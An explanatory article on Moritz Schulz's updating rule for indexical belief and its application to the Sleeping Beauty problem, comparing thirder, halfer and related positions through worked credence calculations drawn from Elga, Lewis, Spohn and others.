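# Moritz Schulz's updating rule for indexical belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem

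## The Sleeping Beauty problem and beliefs about what time it is

In formal epistemology, an updating rule states how a rational person's degrees of belief should change over time. Moritz Schulz's *The Dynamics of Indexical Belief* (2010) proposes such a rule for beliefs about what time it is now and applies it to the Sleeping Beauty problem. The rule has two steps: first adjust the old beliefs for the time that has passed, then take in the new evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman called Beauty wakes during an experiment without knowing what day it is, and the question is how confident she should then be that a fair coin landed heads. Most of the dispute is over whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3. According to Spohn's *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* (2017), Schulz's approach makes her confidence in heads half her confidence that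 today is Monday. Her confidence in heads is therefore 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday, which she has no grounds to be, and 1/3 only if her confidence that it is Monday is 2/3. Schulz did not settle how confident she should be that it is Monday.

### The experiment

On Sunday night researchers put Beauty to sleep until Wednesday. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, for a few minutes on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and after the Monday waking they give her a drug that erases all memory of it. Beauty learns the whole plan on Sunday and remains certain of it throughout. The wakings feel exactly alike, so when she wakes she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Someone then asks her how likely she thinks it is that the coin landed heads.

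The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the case in 1997. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) made it a standard problem in philosophy. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and the first examples of the kind to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. He remarks that the case does not require a real drug, since all that matters is that Beauty believes the set-up to be as the researchers describe it. On Monday no drug has yet affected her memory, and she is unsure of the day only because she knows that a Tuesday waking would seem just the same.

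### Credence over times as well as worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Philosophers usually assign credences to possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Two worlds, one with heads and one with tails, are enough to represent beliefs about a coin toss, but not Beauty's beliefs about what day it is. The tails world contains both a Monday waking and a Tuesday waking, so even if she knew every fact about the history of the world, including that the coin had landed tails, she could still wonder whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

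She would lack a self-locating (or indexical) belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is. The classic treatment is Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), which gives the example of an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978. He knows what sort of world he lives in, and he knows that he spends that night awake, wondering what time it is. At 3:49 a.m. he still does not know that it is 3:49 a.m. Learning more facts about the world would not help him, because he already knows all the relevant ones.

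Lewis concluded that the objects of belief have to be finer than sets of possible worlds. One way to make them so, which he took over from W. V. Quine, is to use centered worlds: possible worlds together with a marked position in them. The position can be a person at a time, or a point in space and time. Since Beauty knows who she is, a time is enough here, and a centered world is then simply a pair of a world and a candidate for "now". When she wakes, three such pairs are open to her:

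- heads-Monday
- tails-Monday
- tails-Tuesday

The fourth combination, heads-Tuesday, is a day she sleeps through, so her being awake excludes it.

"The coin landed heads" is an eternal proposition, meaning that if it is true at one time in a world, it is true at every time in that world. The truth of "Today is Monday" depends only on the day, so it is true at both heads-Monday and tails-Monday and false on Tuesday. Many propositions belong to neither class. For instance, the truth of "Beauty is awake now" depends on both the day and the coin, and it is true at three of the four combinations.

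### Conditionalization and the passing of time

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. Someone who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt as her new credence in any proposition A her old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E), provided that P_old(E) is greater than 0.

In effect she strikes out every possibility incompatible with E and scales up the rest until they sum to 1, keeping their proportions.

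Lewis (1999) gives a well-known betting argument for the rule in *Why conditionalize?*, which he wrote as a handout in 1972 and published much later. Suppose Ann's credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.8, but on seeing the barometer fall she would move to a credence of only 0.6. A bookmaker sells her two bets today. One pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains. The other pays 80 cents if the barometer does not fall. She values the pair at 80 cents and pays that for it. If the barometer does not fall, she gets her 80 cents back. If it falls, the bookmaker buys a bet from her that pays $1 if it rains, for the 60 cents she now thinks fair. Their two bets on rain cancel out, and Ann is 20 cents down. She has risked a loss with no chance of gain, and the bookmaker never knew anything that she did not. For Lewis, the loss mattered mainly because it shows that Ann holds two contradictory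 opinions about the value of the same transaction.

The argument works because whether it rains on that particular day doesn't change over time, so the bet she bought and the bet she sold pay out on the same condition. But "Today is Thursday" is true on Thursday and false on Friday, so someone can believe it one day and reject it the next without having made a mistake.

Conditionalization fails for beliefs about what time it is, as an example from Spohn shows. On Thursday, a man is certain that it is Thursday. Once he is aware that a day has passed, he should be certain that it is Friday. His credence in "today is Thursday" should fall from 1 to 0, and his credence in "today is Friday" should rise from 0 to 1. Conditionalization permits neither change, because it can never lower a credence of 1 or raise a credence of 0. Let E be any evidence with P_old(E) > 0. If P_old(Thursday) = 1, then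 P_old(Thursday and E) = P_old(E), so P_old(Thursday | E) = 1. If P_old(Friday) = 0, then P_old(Friday and E) = 0, so P_old(Friday | E) = 0.

The man may have learned something on which to conditionalize, but Spohn thinks it matters more that he didn't need to. Even if he had shut his eyes and stopped his ears, his beliefs would still have changed, and rationally. He also hasn't changed his mind about any eternal proposition. If it rained on Thursday, he still believes that it rained on Thursday, though he would now say "yesterday".

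Jeffrey conditionalization, Richard Jeffrey's generalization for uncertain evidence, does not solve the problem. It lets experience change the credences of some exclusive alternatives while holding fixed the credences conditional on each alternative. But on Thursday the man gave Friday a credence of 0, so he has no credences conditional on its being Friday to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) credits Namjoong Kim with showing in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule fails here just as badly as standard conditionalization, and reports a general consensus that both rules need to be amended or supplemented. Bayesians designed them for inquiries into facts that don't change over time, such as the atomic number of lead.

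Lewis is often said to have overlooked this, perhaps wrongly. In 1979 he asked what happens to decision theory when centered worlds replace worlds, and answered "very little", adding that "all else is just as before". Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, calls this answer untenable because, under conditionalization, a person who sees an accurate clock read 9:00 would have to stay certain that it is 9:00 when the clock reads 9:01. This criticism of the rule is right, but Schwarz, in *Lewis on updating and self-location*, finds little textual evidence that Lewis ever thought conditionalization sufficient for such beliefs. Schwarz points to a 1996 footnote in which Lewis describes a sleepless night. Lewis turns out the light just before midnight, and his credence gradually shifts from "it is before midnight" to "it is after midnight". He finds it far from obvious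 that this shift follows Jeffrey's rule, let alone plain conditionalization.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

A quick argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga mentions this argument, but his own relies on two premises about what Beauty would believe if she learned a little more.

Suppose first that someone told Beauty, on waking, that the coin had landed tails. She would know that she was in tails-Monday or tails-Tuesday. Her experience is the same in both, and so are the eternal propositions that are true. Elga uses what he calls a highly restricted principle of indifference to infer that she should give them equal credence. Her credences after learning tails should match her earlier credences conditional on tails, so P(tails-Monday) = P(tails-Tuesday) when she wakes, before she is told how the coin landed.

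For the second premise, Elga changes the timing of the toss. The researchers have to wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they can toss it after that waking. Her credence in heads should not depend on which procedure they use. If they toss the coin after the waking and she first learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is her credence that a fair coin yet to be tossed will land heads. This should be 1/2, and Elga takes it to be irrelevant that a second waking depends on the result. So P(heads | Monday) = 1/2, which means that P(heads-Monday) = P(tails-Monday).

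All three possibilities therefore have the same credence, and since their credences sum to 1, each gets 1/3. Heads is true in only one of them, so the credence in heads is 1/3. Someone who accepts this answer is called a thirder.

Elga found the result peculiar. Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has lost no memories and received no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out some possible world. She could also have foreseen the change. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, anyone who is certain that she will have credence x tomorrow, without new information or a mishap in between, should have credence x today. Beauty violates this principle on Sunday. Elga's explanation is that what time it is has become relevant to the coin's outcome. On Sunday she might have been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, but the answer made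 no difference to her credence in heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday, so her overall credence has to lie between the two.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

In his 2001 reply to Elga, Lewis turned that same peculiarity into an objection. His premise, which Spohn quotes, was that "only new evidence, centered or uncentered, produces a change in credence". Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and what waking would be like. Lewis therefore thought that waking gives her no new evidence about whether the coin landed heads or tails, and that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

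Lewis kept Elga's first premise, so the 1/2 that remains after heads gets 1/2 divides equally between tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday, at 1/4 each. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-Tuesday. The other two possibilities keep their proportions, so her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. A Lewisian halfer is anyone who gives both answers, 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday.

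Elga and Lewis disagree less than their answers suggest, because both can accept the same relation between Beauty's credence in heads on waking and her credence in heads given that it is Monday. If the first is h and the two tails possibilities are equally likely, the second must be 2h / (1 + h). Elga starts from a credence of 1/2 given Monday and works back to 1/3 on waking, while Lewis starts from 1/2 on waking and works forward to 2/3 given Monday. The two credences can't both be 1/2 under this formula, so each philosopher has to reject the other's starting point.

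Lewis needs a reason to deny that someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a credence of 1/2. He appeals to a proviso in his own Principal Principle, which ties credence to known chance only when one has no evidence that bears on the outcome in some other way. Spohn reports Darren Bradley's argument for applying this proviso to Beauty. If she learned that it was Tuesday, she would know that the coin had landed tails, however fair it was. That evidence clearly falls under the proviso, and Bradley argues that if "it is Tuesday" does, "it is Monday" must too.

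A third group, the double halfers, hold that her credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and remain 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Meacham defends a rule with this effect, under which evidence that rules out only a time, and no whole world, does not change her credences in the worlds.

### What a general rule would have to supply

The man who goes from Thursday to Friday with his eyes shut is a problem for Lewis's premise that only new evidence changes credences. His credences change, as they should, and it is at least doubtful that evidence changes them. So "she learned nothing new" cannot settle the Sleeping Beauty problem without a theory of how the mere passing of time affects belief. Elga ended his paper by saying that the problem raises at least one new question about how a rational agent should update. The man's case does not refute the answer 1/2, however, since nothing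 in it affects his credence in an eternal proposition such as heads.

Many philosophers answer that a person's present evidence fixes what she should now believe about the time, whatever self-locating beliefs she had before. Schwarz describes this view in *Belief update* before turning to an alternative. Meacham shows that such a view can allow credences to change without relevant evidence. Suppose someone watching an accurate clock at 9:00 divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the world. At 9:01 she has learned nothing that favors either, so surely her credence should still be equally divided. But if she works out her credences afresh from the evidence and some initial distribution over centered worlds, nothing so far guarantees this. The 9:01 possibilities are different centered worlds from the 9:00 ones and might have started with different weights.

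Schulz is among those who keep the link between present and earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups his proposal with Kim's, on which Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday should match Wednesday's credence that it rains today. A person who always knows the date can follow this rule by shifting each belief about time by one day. Beauty does not know the date and cannot tell how long she has slept. What general rule governs beliefs about the present time when a person is unsure both what time it is and how much time has passed, and what credence in heads does that rule allow Beauty when she wakes?

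## Schulz's rule: adjust for the time passed, then conditionalize

In *The Dynamics of Indexical Belief*, Schulz starts from the idea that someone who has learned nothing new should be as confident on Friday that "it rained yesterday" as she was on Thursday that "it is raining today". He develops this idea into a constraint on how indexical beliefs may change. The easier case is a person who knows how much time has passed.

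### When the elapsed time is known

Schulz assigns credences to sentences as used in a context, which is a time and a place. Faria Cholodovskis (2025), in *What Was True Yesterday Might Not Be True Today*, sets out his rules in this notation. If A is a sentence and x is the distance between an earlier context and the present one, then A[x] is the sentence that would have expressed in the earlier context what A expresses now. If x is one day, "it rained yesterday" becomes "it is raining today", and "today is Friday" becomes "tomorrow is Friday". Distances can also cover places, though only times matter for Beauty. For someone who has walked a mile north, "here" becomes "a mile north of here".

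A person who has gained no evidence should then have P_new(A) = P_old(A[x]). Continuous Conditionalization, the first of Schulz's two rules, adds the evidence E in a second step:

1. P_shifted(A) = P_old(A[x])
2. P_new(A) = P_shifted(A | E)

Together the steps give P_new(A) = P_old(A[x] | E[x]).

Suppose that on Thursday night a man thinks there is a 50% chance of rain before morning. If it rains, the street will certainly be wet tomorrow. If it doesn't, there is a 1/4 chance that street cleaners will wet it. On Friday morning he looks out and sees a wet street. Adjusting for the time passed turns his credence of 1/2 in "it will rain tonight" into a credence of 1/2 in "it rained last night". Conditionalizing on the wet street then raises it to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 4/5. This equals his Thursday credence in "it will rain tonight" conditional on "the street will be wet tomorrow".

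The first step also updates his beliefs about what day it is, which plain conditionalization could not do. On Thursday he was certain of "tomorrow is Friday", so on Friday he is certain of "today is Friday".

### When the elapsed time is uncertain

Continuous Conditionalization needs a definite x. Someone who wakes without knowing how long she has slept can't tell which of her old opinions corresponds to a given present one. For her Schulz has a second rule, Approximated Continuous Conditionalization. She works out what her credence would be for each distance x that she thinks possible, and takes the average, weighted by how likely she now thinks each distance is:

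P_new(A) = sum over x of P_new(x has passed) × P_old(A[x] | E[x])

Like the first rule, the second uses the old credences and the new evidence, but it also needs the person's present credences about how much time has passed. If she is certain how much has passed, the sum has a single term and the second rule reduces to the first.

Spohn discusses a case from a survey by Michael Titelbaum that shows what the averaging does. On July 4 a man called Rip has a credence of 0.7 in "it rains today". He falls asleep and wakes up much later, not knowing what day it is. Titelbaum suspects that rules which shift old beliefs have trouble determining which proposition should now get 0.7. Spohn sees no trouble, because if Rip knew on July 4 that it was July 4, he should still give 0.7 to "it rained on July 4". There need not be any sentence about yesterday or the day before to which he gives 0.7, since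 those credences depend on how long he thinks he slept.

Suppose Rip's sleep was shorter, and he thinks it equally likely that he slept one day or two. Suppose also that on July 4 his credence was 0.7 in rain that day and 0.3 in rain the next day. "It rained yesterday" is about July 4 if he slept one day and about July 5 if he slept two. With no further evidence, his credence in it should be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, which differs from his earlier credence for either day.

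Schulz noted that his rule resembles Jeffrey conditionalization. Both rules average old conditional credences, weighted by new credences in some exclusive alternatives, here the possible distances. But Jeffrey's rule conditions on the alternatives themselves, so it fails for the man who was certain that it was Thursday. Schulz's rule instead uses the old credence in A[x] conditional on E[x], a translated sentence given translated evidence. The man can apply this rule because he has opinions about tomorrow.

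The formula only partly determines a person's weights. New evidence must end up with credence 1, so if she learns something about how long she slept, her weights must agree with it. Her earlier beliefs about the world may also affect how much time she should expect to have passed. In a passage that Faria Cholodovskis quotes, Schulz says only that the rule "imposes some constraints" on these credences. Two people with the same old beliefs and the same evidence could therefore satisfy the rule with different weights and end up with different credences.

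### Spohn's version of the shift

Spohn explains more fully where the weights come from, because he separates a person's sense of time from her other evidence. Suppose that between two moments she has only her inner sense of time to go on. At the later moment she has some credence p(z) that z units of time have passed. She cannot rationally think that time has run backward, so z is never negative, but Spohn finds no other rational constraint on p. A bad sense of time is no more irrational than bad eyesight, though it is a good reason to check a watch often.

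Her new credence that now is t' then adds up all the ways of getting there:

P_shifted(now is t') = sum of P_old(now is t) × p(z), over all t and z with t + z = t'

Spohn's example is a person who was unsure whether it was June 6 or June 7 and is now also unsure whether one day or two have passed. Suppose her old credences were 0.6 for June 6 and 0.4 for June 7, and she now gives 0.7 to one day having passed and 0.3 to two. It is June 7 now only if it was June 6 and one day has passed, so June 7 gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It is June 9 only if it was June 7 and two days have passed, so June 9 gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It is June 8 if it was June 6 and two days have passed, or if it was June 7 and one day has passed, so June 8 gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

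The shift moves the credence of each centered world, a pair of a time t and a world w, to the pairs (t + z, w) in the proportions p(z). This may spread a world's credence over more times than before, but the world's total stays the same, so the shift doesn't change the credence of any eternal proposition. Spohn suggests that this may be what people have in mind when they deny that the mere passing of time can bring about a "genuine" change of belief, and he notes that Bradley had already reached the same conclusion. Any change in Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes must therefore come from something other than the shift.

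All this depends on multiplying P_old(now is t) by p(z), which assumes that the person's uncertainty about how much time has passed is independent of her earlier uncertainty about what time it was. The assumption fails if, for instance, June 6 was a feast day and she tends to sleep through the day after a feast. Two days would then be a better guess if she started from June 6 than from June 7, and 0.6 × 0.3 would be too low. Spohn admits that he has "not much to offer" in defense of the assumption, except that he has no idea how an uncertainty produced by our inner sense of time could depend on the earlier one. That is reasonable for a bare feeling that a day or so has gone by, but less convincing for an estimate that draws on what the person knows about herself, as most people's estimates do. Schulz's averaging formula has the same problem, since how much time has passed affects the result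 only by selecting a translation and a weight.

### Adding the evidence

After the shift, the agent conditionalizes in the ordinary way. Spohn describes the evidence as usually being that the world is in a certain state now. Someone who looks at her watch sees that the hands now point to ten, and she infers that it is ten because she believes the watch is right. Her new credence in each time should be proportional to her credence in it after the shift, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be at that time. A church clock that she knows is broken gives her no information about the time, because it is equally likely to show ten at any hour.

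The woman in June now looks out of the window and sees a market. She was certain that there is a market on June 8 and gave a probability of 1/2 to there being one on each of the other days. Her credence in seeing a market was therefore 0.46 + 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.73, and her credence that it is June 8 rises to 0.46 / 0.73, or about 0.63.

| Day | After the shift | After seeing the market |
|---|---|---|
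| June 7 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| June 8 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| June 9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Schulz's averaging formula gives the same result if the weights are her new credences about the elapsed time, which already take account of what she has seen. A market was a little more likely if two days had passed (0.8) than if one had (0.7), so seeing it raises her credence in two days from 0.30 to about 0.33. With these new weights the formula gives 0.630 for June 8, as before, whereas her old credences would give 0.625. The formula therefore has to use the new ones, though the difference here is small.

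Spohn describes Continuous Conditionalization as exactly his own two-step procedure. He is right about the order of the steps, but his shift also covers a person who is unsure how much time has passed. He compares Approximated Continuous Conditionalization to his own formula for learning when the time is uncertain. His formula sums over what time it is now, whereas Schulz's sums over how much time has passed. For someone who knew the time at the start, as Beauty does on Sunday, each amount of elapsed time corresponds to exactly one present time, so the two sums run over the same possibilities.

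Spohn puts the shift first because experience corrects our sense of time. If the woman read the date in a newspaper and only afterward applied the shift, she would go from knowing the date to being unsure of it again, only because her inner clock is vague. The problem is worse in the market example. She sees that there is a market *now*, but before the shift "now" could only be June 6 or June 7, and a market has a probability of 1/2 on each day. If she conditionalized first, seeing the market would make no difference, and she would end up with the credences in the middle column. Spohn concedes that separating the two steps is artificial, because in real life they happen together and experience accounts for nearly all of the updating.

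Sarah Moss divides updating in a similar way in *Updating as Communication* (2012). In her procedure, a person first uses what she recalls from her earlier self to form a hypothetical set of credences, and then changes these to reflect what she has genuinely learned since. Moss models the first step on communication, with the earlier self as the speaker. A hearer who is told "I am hungry" doesn't conclude that she herself is hungry, and someone who remembers thinking "it is raining now" has to make a similar adjustment. Moss's procedure differs from Schulz's mainly in that it starts from what the person recalls, while his formulas start from her old credences, whether or not she still remembers them all. Kim's rule belongs to the same family, but he supports it differently, appealing in *Sleeping Beauty and shifted Jeffrey conditionalization* (2009) to Haim Gaifman's Expert Principle, on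 which one should adopt the credences of anyone one treats as an expert.

### The Prisoner

In the June example, the evidence served only to establish the date. Evidence can also change a person's credence in an eternal proposition, even one that has nothing to do with dates, as in Frank Arntzenius's Prisoner (2003). A dictator has tossed a fair coin to decide whether you will go free within a day or stay in prison for three years. At 6 p.m. guards lock you in an empty cell with a light on and no clock. They tell you that the light will go off a minute before midnight if you are to stay, and will keep burning if you are to go free. You stay awake and watch it.

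Spohn works out your credences at 11 p.m. On your sense of time alone, he supposes, they would be as follows:

- 9 p.m.: 1/9
- 10 p.m.: 2/9
- 11 p.m.: 3/9
- midnight: 2/9
- 1 a.m.: 1/9

Your credence in release is still 1/2, since so far you have only shifted your credences. But you also see that the light is on. Before midnight it would be on either way, and from midnight onward it would be on only if you were going free. Your credence that the light would be on was therefore 6/9 + 1/2 × 3/9 = 5/6. Conditionalizing on the light being on raises your credence that it is still before midnight from 2/3 to 4/5.

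At 6 p.m. you knew the time, so each possible present hour corresponds to one distance from then. Your old credence in release was 1/2 given that the light would be on at some hour before midnight, and 1 given that it would be on at midnight or later. Schulz's averaging formula then gives you a new credence in release of 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1 = 3/5.

So at 11 p.m. you are somewhat more confident of release than you were at 6 p.m., even though the light would be on at 11 p.m. however the coin landed. Someone with a watch would learn nothing from the light and stay at 1/2. But you don't know that it is 11 p.m., and a burning light favors release to the extent that it might already be past midnight. Your change in confidence is a rational response to your evidence, which also raises your credence in the correct hour, 11 p.m., from 1/3 to 2/5.

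At 1 a.m. the light is still on. Spohn supposes that your credence is 1/4 that one hour has passed since 11 p.m., 1/2 that two have, and 1/4 that three have. He calculates your credence in release as 36/41 (about 0.88) if you did not look at the light at 11 p.m. and 6/7 (about 0.86) if you did. He attributes the small difference to your different starting points, but his own rules give 36/41 in both cases. A light that is on at 1 a.m. was also on at 11 p.m., so having seen it on then adds no evidence to seeing it on now.

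Spohn's mistake is in the second calculation, where he still gives the light a probability of 1/2 of being on after midnight. That was correct before you looked. Once you have seen the light at 11 p.m., your credence in release is 3/5, and it is higher the later you think it is. The shift has to preserve this connection. It leaves 3/5, or 36/60, on release and 5/60 on your having to stay while it is not yet midnight. The light is on only in these cases, and release has 36/41 of their total probability. A person who is unsure of the time therefore has to shift her credences in whole centered worlds. If she shifts only her beliefs about the hour and fills in the rest afterward, she loses what she has learned about how the hour and the coin are connected.

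## What the rule implies for Beauty's credence in heads

When Beauty wakes, she knows that one or two days have passed since Sunday, but not which. Approximated Continuous Conditionalization covers this kind of uncertainty. To apply it, she needs two of her Sunday credences and one of her new ones.

### Half her credence in Monday

Her evidence on waking is "I am awake now". If one day has passed, the matching sentence on Sunday was "I will be awake tomorrow". She was already certain of that, so her credence in heads conditional on it was still 1/2. If two days have passed, the matching sentence was "I will be awake the day after tomorrow". The researchers wake her on Tuesday only after tails, so her credence in heads conditional on that was 0. Heads is an eternal proposition and needs no adjustment. Schulz's averaging formula then gives

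P_new(heads) = P_new(Monday) × 1/2 + P_new(Tuesday) × 0 = 1/2 × P_new(Monday).

Spohn identifies this as equation (11) of Schulz's paper.

The same result follows from shifting first and conditionalizing afterward. Suppose the shift puts a credence of m on Monday and 1 − m on Tuesday, independently of the coin. Before Beauty takes account of being awake, heads-Monday and tails-Monday have m/2 each, and heads-Tuesday and tails-Tuesday have (1 − m)/2 each. Being awake rules out heads-Tuesday. The other three possibilities have a total of (1 + m)/2, and dividing by this total gives

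- P_new(heads) = (m/2) / ((1 + m)/2) = m/(1 + m)
- P_new(Monday) = m / ((1 + m)/2) = 2m/(1 + m)

The second is always twice the first, whatever m is.

| m (Monday, before she takes account of being awake) | Heads on waking | Monday on waking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If Beauty has any doubt that it is Monday, her credence in heads must be below 1/2. But the rule doesn't favor 1/3 over other values below 1/2. If m were 1/4, for instance, her credence in heads would be 1/5. Kim's related shifting rule also implies only that her credence in heads should be less than 1/2, which he calls the "Lesser view". According to Spohn, Schulz concluded that halfers are wrong because they could be right only if Beauty were certain that it is Monday, but he did not say how confident of Monday she should be.

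The factor of 1/2 in the equation is her Sunday credence in heads. Elga's argument for the corresponding premise relied on the coin's known chances, which Schulz's rule doesn't need. Spohn suggests replacing the coin with an event for which talk of chances makes no sense, and in which Beauty has only a personal credence of x on Sunday. Suppose the experimenters wake her a second time only if an old letter is a forgery, and her Sunday credence that it is genuine is 0.8. Her credence on waking that the letter is genuine should then be 0.8 times her credence that today is Monday. The puzzle remains in this version, even though neither side can appeal to the fairness of the coin.

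### Getting from the equation to 1/3

The shorter way to get 1/3 is to add Elga's indifference premise, that tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday are equally likely. If Beauty's credence in Monday is M, Schulz's equation gives heads-Monday a credence of M/2, which leaves M/2 for tails-Monday and 1 − M for tails-Tuesday. Setting the last two equal gives M = 2/3, so her credence in heads is M/2 = 1/3. Lewis also accepted the indifference premise, so adopting Schulz's rule would have made him a thirder.

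The other way is to fix m directly. In *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday*, Karlander and Spectre have Beauty call the day on which she wakes "this day" and ask how likely it was to be a day on which the researchers wake her, leaving aside the fact that she is awake. They set m at 1/2. She is certain to be woken on Monday and has a 1/2 chance of being woken on Tuesday, so the probability that this day is a waking day is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. After tails she is woken on both days, so her credence in tails, given that this day is a waking day, is (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/3.

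Karlander and Spectre suspect that people who want to favor Monday, rather than set m to 1/2, are either using the information that Beauty is awake too early or are swayed by Monday's coming first. As a test, they propose reversing the days, so that Tuesday's waking is certain and Monday's depends on the coin. Anyone who now finds Tuesday more likely is using the waking information too early. Spohn admits that there can't be much of a positive argument for m = 1/2. He applies a principle of indifference to Beauty's state just before she wakes, because in the story she has no hunch about how long she has slept and no information that favors either day. If she did have a hunch that little time had passed, he would let her use it, but he would regard that as a different story.

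Elga applied indifference after the waking, and only given tails. Applying it before the waking gives the same result here, but Spohn prefers to do so because waking can be evidence about the day. For example, if the researchers woke Beauty on Tuesday after only half of the tails tosses, being awake would favor Monday over Tuesday by two to one, even given tails.

One might object that a sleeping person has no credences just before she wakes. Spohn replies that people keep their beliefs when they fall asleep, and that Beauty's credences at that moment are dispositional. Karlander and Spectre avoid the problem with a variant called BELL, in which Beauty is awake on both days and loses her memory of Monday in between. A bell rings at 6 p.m. on Monday however the coin lands, and at 6 p.m. on Tuesday only if it lands tails. At 5:59 she is awake and can have a credence of 3/4 that the bell will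 ring. When it rings, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. A halfer can point out that in BELL she might have heard nothing and learned that the coin had landed heads, whereas in the original problem she can never notice that she is still asleep. But Karlander and Spectre consider it a superficial fact about humans that they must be awake to reason.

Spohn also supports a credence of 2/3 in Monday with an analogy that is meant not to rely on indifference. Six mountaineers set out on a climb, and you have some credence in each one's safe return. You later see the first one come back, too wrapped up to recognize. Spohn holds that your credence that it is a particular climber should be your earlier credence in that climber's return divided by the sum of your credences in all six returns. By the same reasoning, since Beauty had a credence of 1 in being awake on Monday and 1/2 in being awake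 on Tuesday, her credence in Monday should be 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Spohn's formula is wrong for the case as he describes it. Suppose there are two climbers, Anna, who is certain to return, and Ben, who has a probability of 1/2. Half the time only Anna comes back, and half the time both do, with each equally likely to be first. So the first climber you see is Anna with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is the credence Lewis gives to Monday. The formula would be right if you had picked out a climber in a way unrelated to returning, such as the one who drew the red rope by lot, and then saw the red rope coming down the mountain. Halfers and thirders disagree about which case better models Beauty's "today", so the example doesn't settle the matter, and the case for 2/3 depends on indifference before waking.

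### What waking teaches her

With m at 1/2, Beauty's credence in "I am awake now" rises from 3/4 to 1 when she wakes. Many halfers find this hard to accept, because she knew on Sunday that the researchers would wake her. Spohn answers by asking which of her Sunday beliefs she should have carried over. She was certain of "I will be awake tomorrow", but to turn that into "I am awake now" she would have to know that today is the day she then called "tomorrow". She was also certain that she would be awake on at least one of the two days, but that doesn't imply that she is awake on this one. For any m, her credence in being awake is (1 + m)/2 before she wakes, so waking teaches her nothing only if m is 1.

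On this account, Beauty first loses track of the day between Sunday and her waking. This shift is not a response to evidence and is neither rational nor irrational in itself. It leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, because a shift never changes the credence of an eternal proposition, but she now has to take seriously the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Waking rules out that possibility, which lowers her credence in heads. Spohn therefore rejects Lewis's premise that only new evidence changes credence, though he thinks she does have new evidence when her credence in heads falls.

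### Where halfers can resist

*Inertia, Optimism and Beauty* (Hawley 2010) argues that when Beauty wakes, she should be certain that it is Monday, a halfer position that few others had considered. The comparison of the main positions below includes this view and assumes that double halfers divide their credence in tails equally between the two days.

| Position | Heads on waking | Monday on waking | Heads after learning that it is Monday | Satisfies Schulz's equation? |
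|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | No |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | No |
| Hawley | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |

A Lewisian or double halfer who is 3/4 confident of Monday would, by Schulz's equation, have to lower her credence in heads to 3/8.

**For Lewis, Monday is evidence for heads.** Karlander and Spectre note that, since heads guarantees that it is Monday, P(heads | Monday) = P(heads) / P(Monday). Schulz's equation is therefore equivalent to P(heads | Monday) = 1/2, and Lewis can escape it only by denying this. He has a principled reason to do so. If Beauty learned nothing about the coin from waking, then after waking she should be certain that it is Monday given heads, but have a credence of only 1/2 that it is Monday given tails. Learning that it is Monday should then double the odds of heads, to two to one, as Bayesians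 would expect with any other evidence. This reasoning doesn't depend on the coin's having a known chance, so it still applies when Spohn replaces the coin.

Spohn answers that the order in which Beauty learns things shouldn't matter. Suppose that just before waking she learned that it was Monday. She would then be certain that exactly one day had passed, and her credence in heads would be 1/2, as it was on Sunday. Finding herself awake wouldn't change this credence, because she already knew that she would be awake on Monday. If she learns the same two facts in the opposite order, her final credence should be the same. Lewis would have to reject either the credences that Spohn gives her before waking or conditionalization on being awake. Ackermans (2026) argues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that Lewisian halfers can't consistently do so.

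If Beauty is a Lewisian halfer, she can also be sold a pair of bets that together lose money however the coin lands. Hawley reports this argument from Kai Draper and Joel Pust, in which the bookmaker goes through the same sleep and memory loss as Beauty, so he never knows more than she does. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after both learn what day it is, her credence in heads is 2/3, and she pays $20 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands heads. She has spent $35 and will get back $30 either way. Lewis had used this kind of argument to defend conditionalization. How much such arguments prove is open to dispute, but this one is awkward for Lewis because both bets are on an eternal proposition and Beauty knows the date when she places each one.

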